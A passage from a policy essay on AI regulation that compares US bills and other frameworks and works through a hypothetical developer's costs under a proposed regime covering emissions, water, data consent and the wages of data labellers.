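None of the three is aimed at wages, emissions or consent to training data. FRONTIER's July version defines a catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, a crime by the model or a loss of control. Neither the exhaust at Southaven nor millions of sexualised pictures would count as a catastrophic risk. The state laws have a similar focus. California, New York and Illinois regulate transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

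Separate bills in Congress address some of the other harms. The CLEAR Act would require developers to send the Register of Copyrights a summary of the copyrighted works in a new model before releasing it (Office of Sen. Schiff (2026)). Another bill, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer used their work. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a broader draft from June included data-centre energy efficiency and whistleblower protection. Using separate bills is reasonable, since a copyright office has no expertise in turbines. But efficiency rules don't limit total emissions, and none of these measures would help data workers abroad.

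| Design or law | Emissions | Local air and water | Data workers | Authors and personal data | Released systems | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casilli | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Data PROOFS | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Catapang | Yes | Water only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN Guiding Principles | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| EU due diligence directive | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | From 2029 |
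| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | No | No | No | No | Severe risks | Not yet law |

### One developer goes through the regime

A hypothetical developer, Tarn, has revenue of $2 billion a year and one data centre that draws 80 megawatts on average. Tarn wants to release a new model. The inspector finds the following.

| Standard | Finding | Result | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 700,800 megawatt-hours, of which 40% has no clean power to match it by the hour. At 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour, that leaves 101,000 tonnes | Pass, after payment | $20.2 million |
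| Water | 0.9 million litres a day in August, against a local limit of 1 million | Pass | None |
| Air | Grid power, with permits and filters for the backup generators | Pass | $1 million |
| Data | Paperwork for all 500 files in a random sample, and a licence for 300,000 books at $50 each | Pass | $15 million |
| Release | Outside tests find no severe problem but delay the launch by six weeks | Pass | $30 million in lost sales |
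| Wages | 400 labellers at an outsourcing firm in Nairobi earn too little | Fail | $0.7 million to correct |

In this example, the labellers are paid $250 a month for a 40-hour week, while the living wage is $350. They also spend five unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks. Paying for those hours at the living-wage rate raises the proper wage to $393.75, so each worker is underpaid by $143.75 a month. Over the project's ten months so far, the shortfall for all the labellers totals $575,000.

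The regulator orders this repair:

1. Tarn pays the $575,000 directly to the workers within 30 days. It may then try to recover the money from the outsourcing firm.
2. It raises the price in its contract so that the firm can afford the proper wage.
3. It keeps the work in Nairobi until the project was due to end, or gives each worker three months' pay, about $470,000 in all.
4. It pays a fine of $1 million. Any fine above $575,000 makes the violation unprofitable on average, even if the regulator catches only half of such cases.
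5. The inspector returns unannounced after six months and compares the payslips with the software's record of when people were logged in.

The regime costs Tarn about $70 million a year, or 3.5% of its revenue, including $3 million for inspections but excluding the back pay and the fine. Delay and carbon account for most of this, and wages for 1%. The price of books could raise the total sharply. At the $3,100 per book in Anthropic's settlement, the licence would cost $930 million, nearly half of Tarn's revenue.

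The public decides in two stages. The county voted on the data centre before construction and insisted on monthly water figures and a share of the revenue. Now a national body considers whether Tarn may release the model. Tarn argues that the model will help doctors, and the body counts only the improvement over models that doctors can already use. The body might well approve. But suppose Tarn also wants to triple the size of its data centre, mainly to make advertising videos. Even if Tarn paid the carbon charge three times over and found more water elsewhere, the public could still reasonably refuse.

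### Would it work?

Developers might move to avoid these rules. Wilson and colleagues warn that their own data tax could send companies to "data tax havens", and they conclude that the rules must reach across borders. The duties should therefore apply to any company that sells in a market, wherever production takes place. A carbon charge would then discourage moves to dirty grids. The charge on Tarn's electricity would be about $6 million on the average French grid and $94 million on the average Indian one, before any deduction for clean power.

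This works only for a market too valuable to abandon, such as the EU or the United States. It also can't stop a developer from moving data work to a country where a living wage is lower. The new workers would at least earn a living wage, but the workers they replaced would be left with three months' pay.

Inspectors may also become too friendly with the companies they inspect. The July version of FRONTIER lets each developer hire its own verifier and provides for a yearly government report on whether verifiers are independent. An earlier draft would have protected verifiers from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. That may help them speak freely, but it removes a reason to be careful. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which again lets developers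 choose who checks them.

SAFE AI's government evaluators would not depend on the developer for payment, but they would still work beside its staff every day, and some would hope for a much better-paid job there. Regular rotation and a waiting period before evaluators could join the developer would help. Letting a union or a residents' group demand a second inspection would also help, because these groups have no contract or future salary to protect.

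Fixed costs would fall hardest on small developers, a criticism Sacks made of Amodei's plan. Tarn's $3 million inspection bill would be 6% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 million. Catapang admits that small teams may lack the software and staff to run the gates. The regime therefore exempts small developers from regular inspections but not from the bans. A five-person firm can pay its labellers for every hour they work and avoid pirate libraries without a compliance department. The rules should count affiliates together, as FRONTIER does, so that a large developer can't avoid inspections by splitting into small companies.

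Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Any threshold gives companies a reason to aim just below it, and even a careful designer can get one wrong. In one of Catapang's examples, a chatbot recommends refunds to 65% of one group and 55% of another. The rule flags any gap above 0.10, so this gap of exactly 0.10 should pass, but the text treats it as a violation. A regime should have few standards and check results more than documents, so in Tarn's case it should give more weight to whether the wages arrived than to whether the company has a wage policy.

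The last objection, that consent can never be complete, is correct. Tarn's inspector found papers for all 500 files in the sample. This makes it likely that fewer than 0.6% of all the files lack papers, but in a collection of 100 million, that could still be almost 600,000 files. The papers may also be wrong, and an author's licence doesn't cover the people she wrote about.

Someone who thinks that any use without consent violates a right must reject every large general-purpose model, including Tarn's. For everyone else, the gap in consent is a reason to require developers to search seriously for owners, respect every refusal and set up a fund for people who come forward later. The developer should also describe its data accurately. It can say that it has papers for nearly all its files, which an inspector can check, but it should not say that everyone consented, which is almost certainly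 false.
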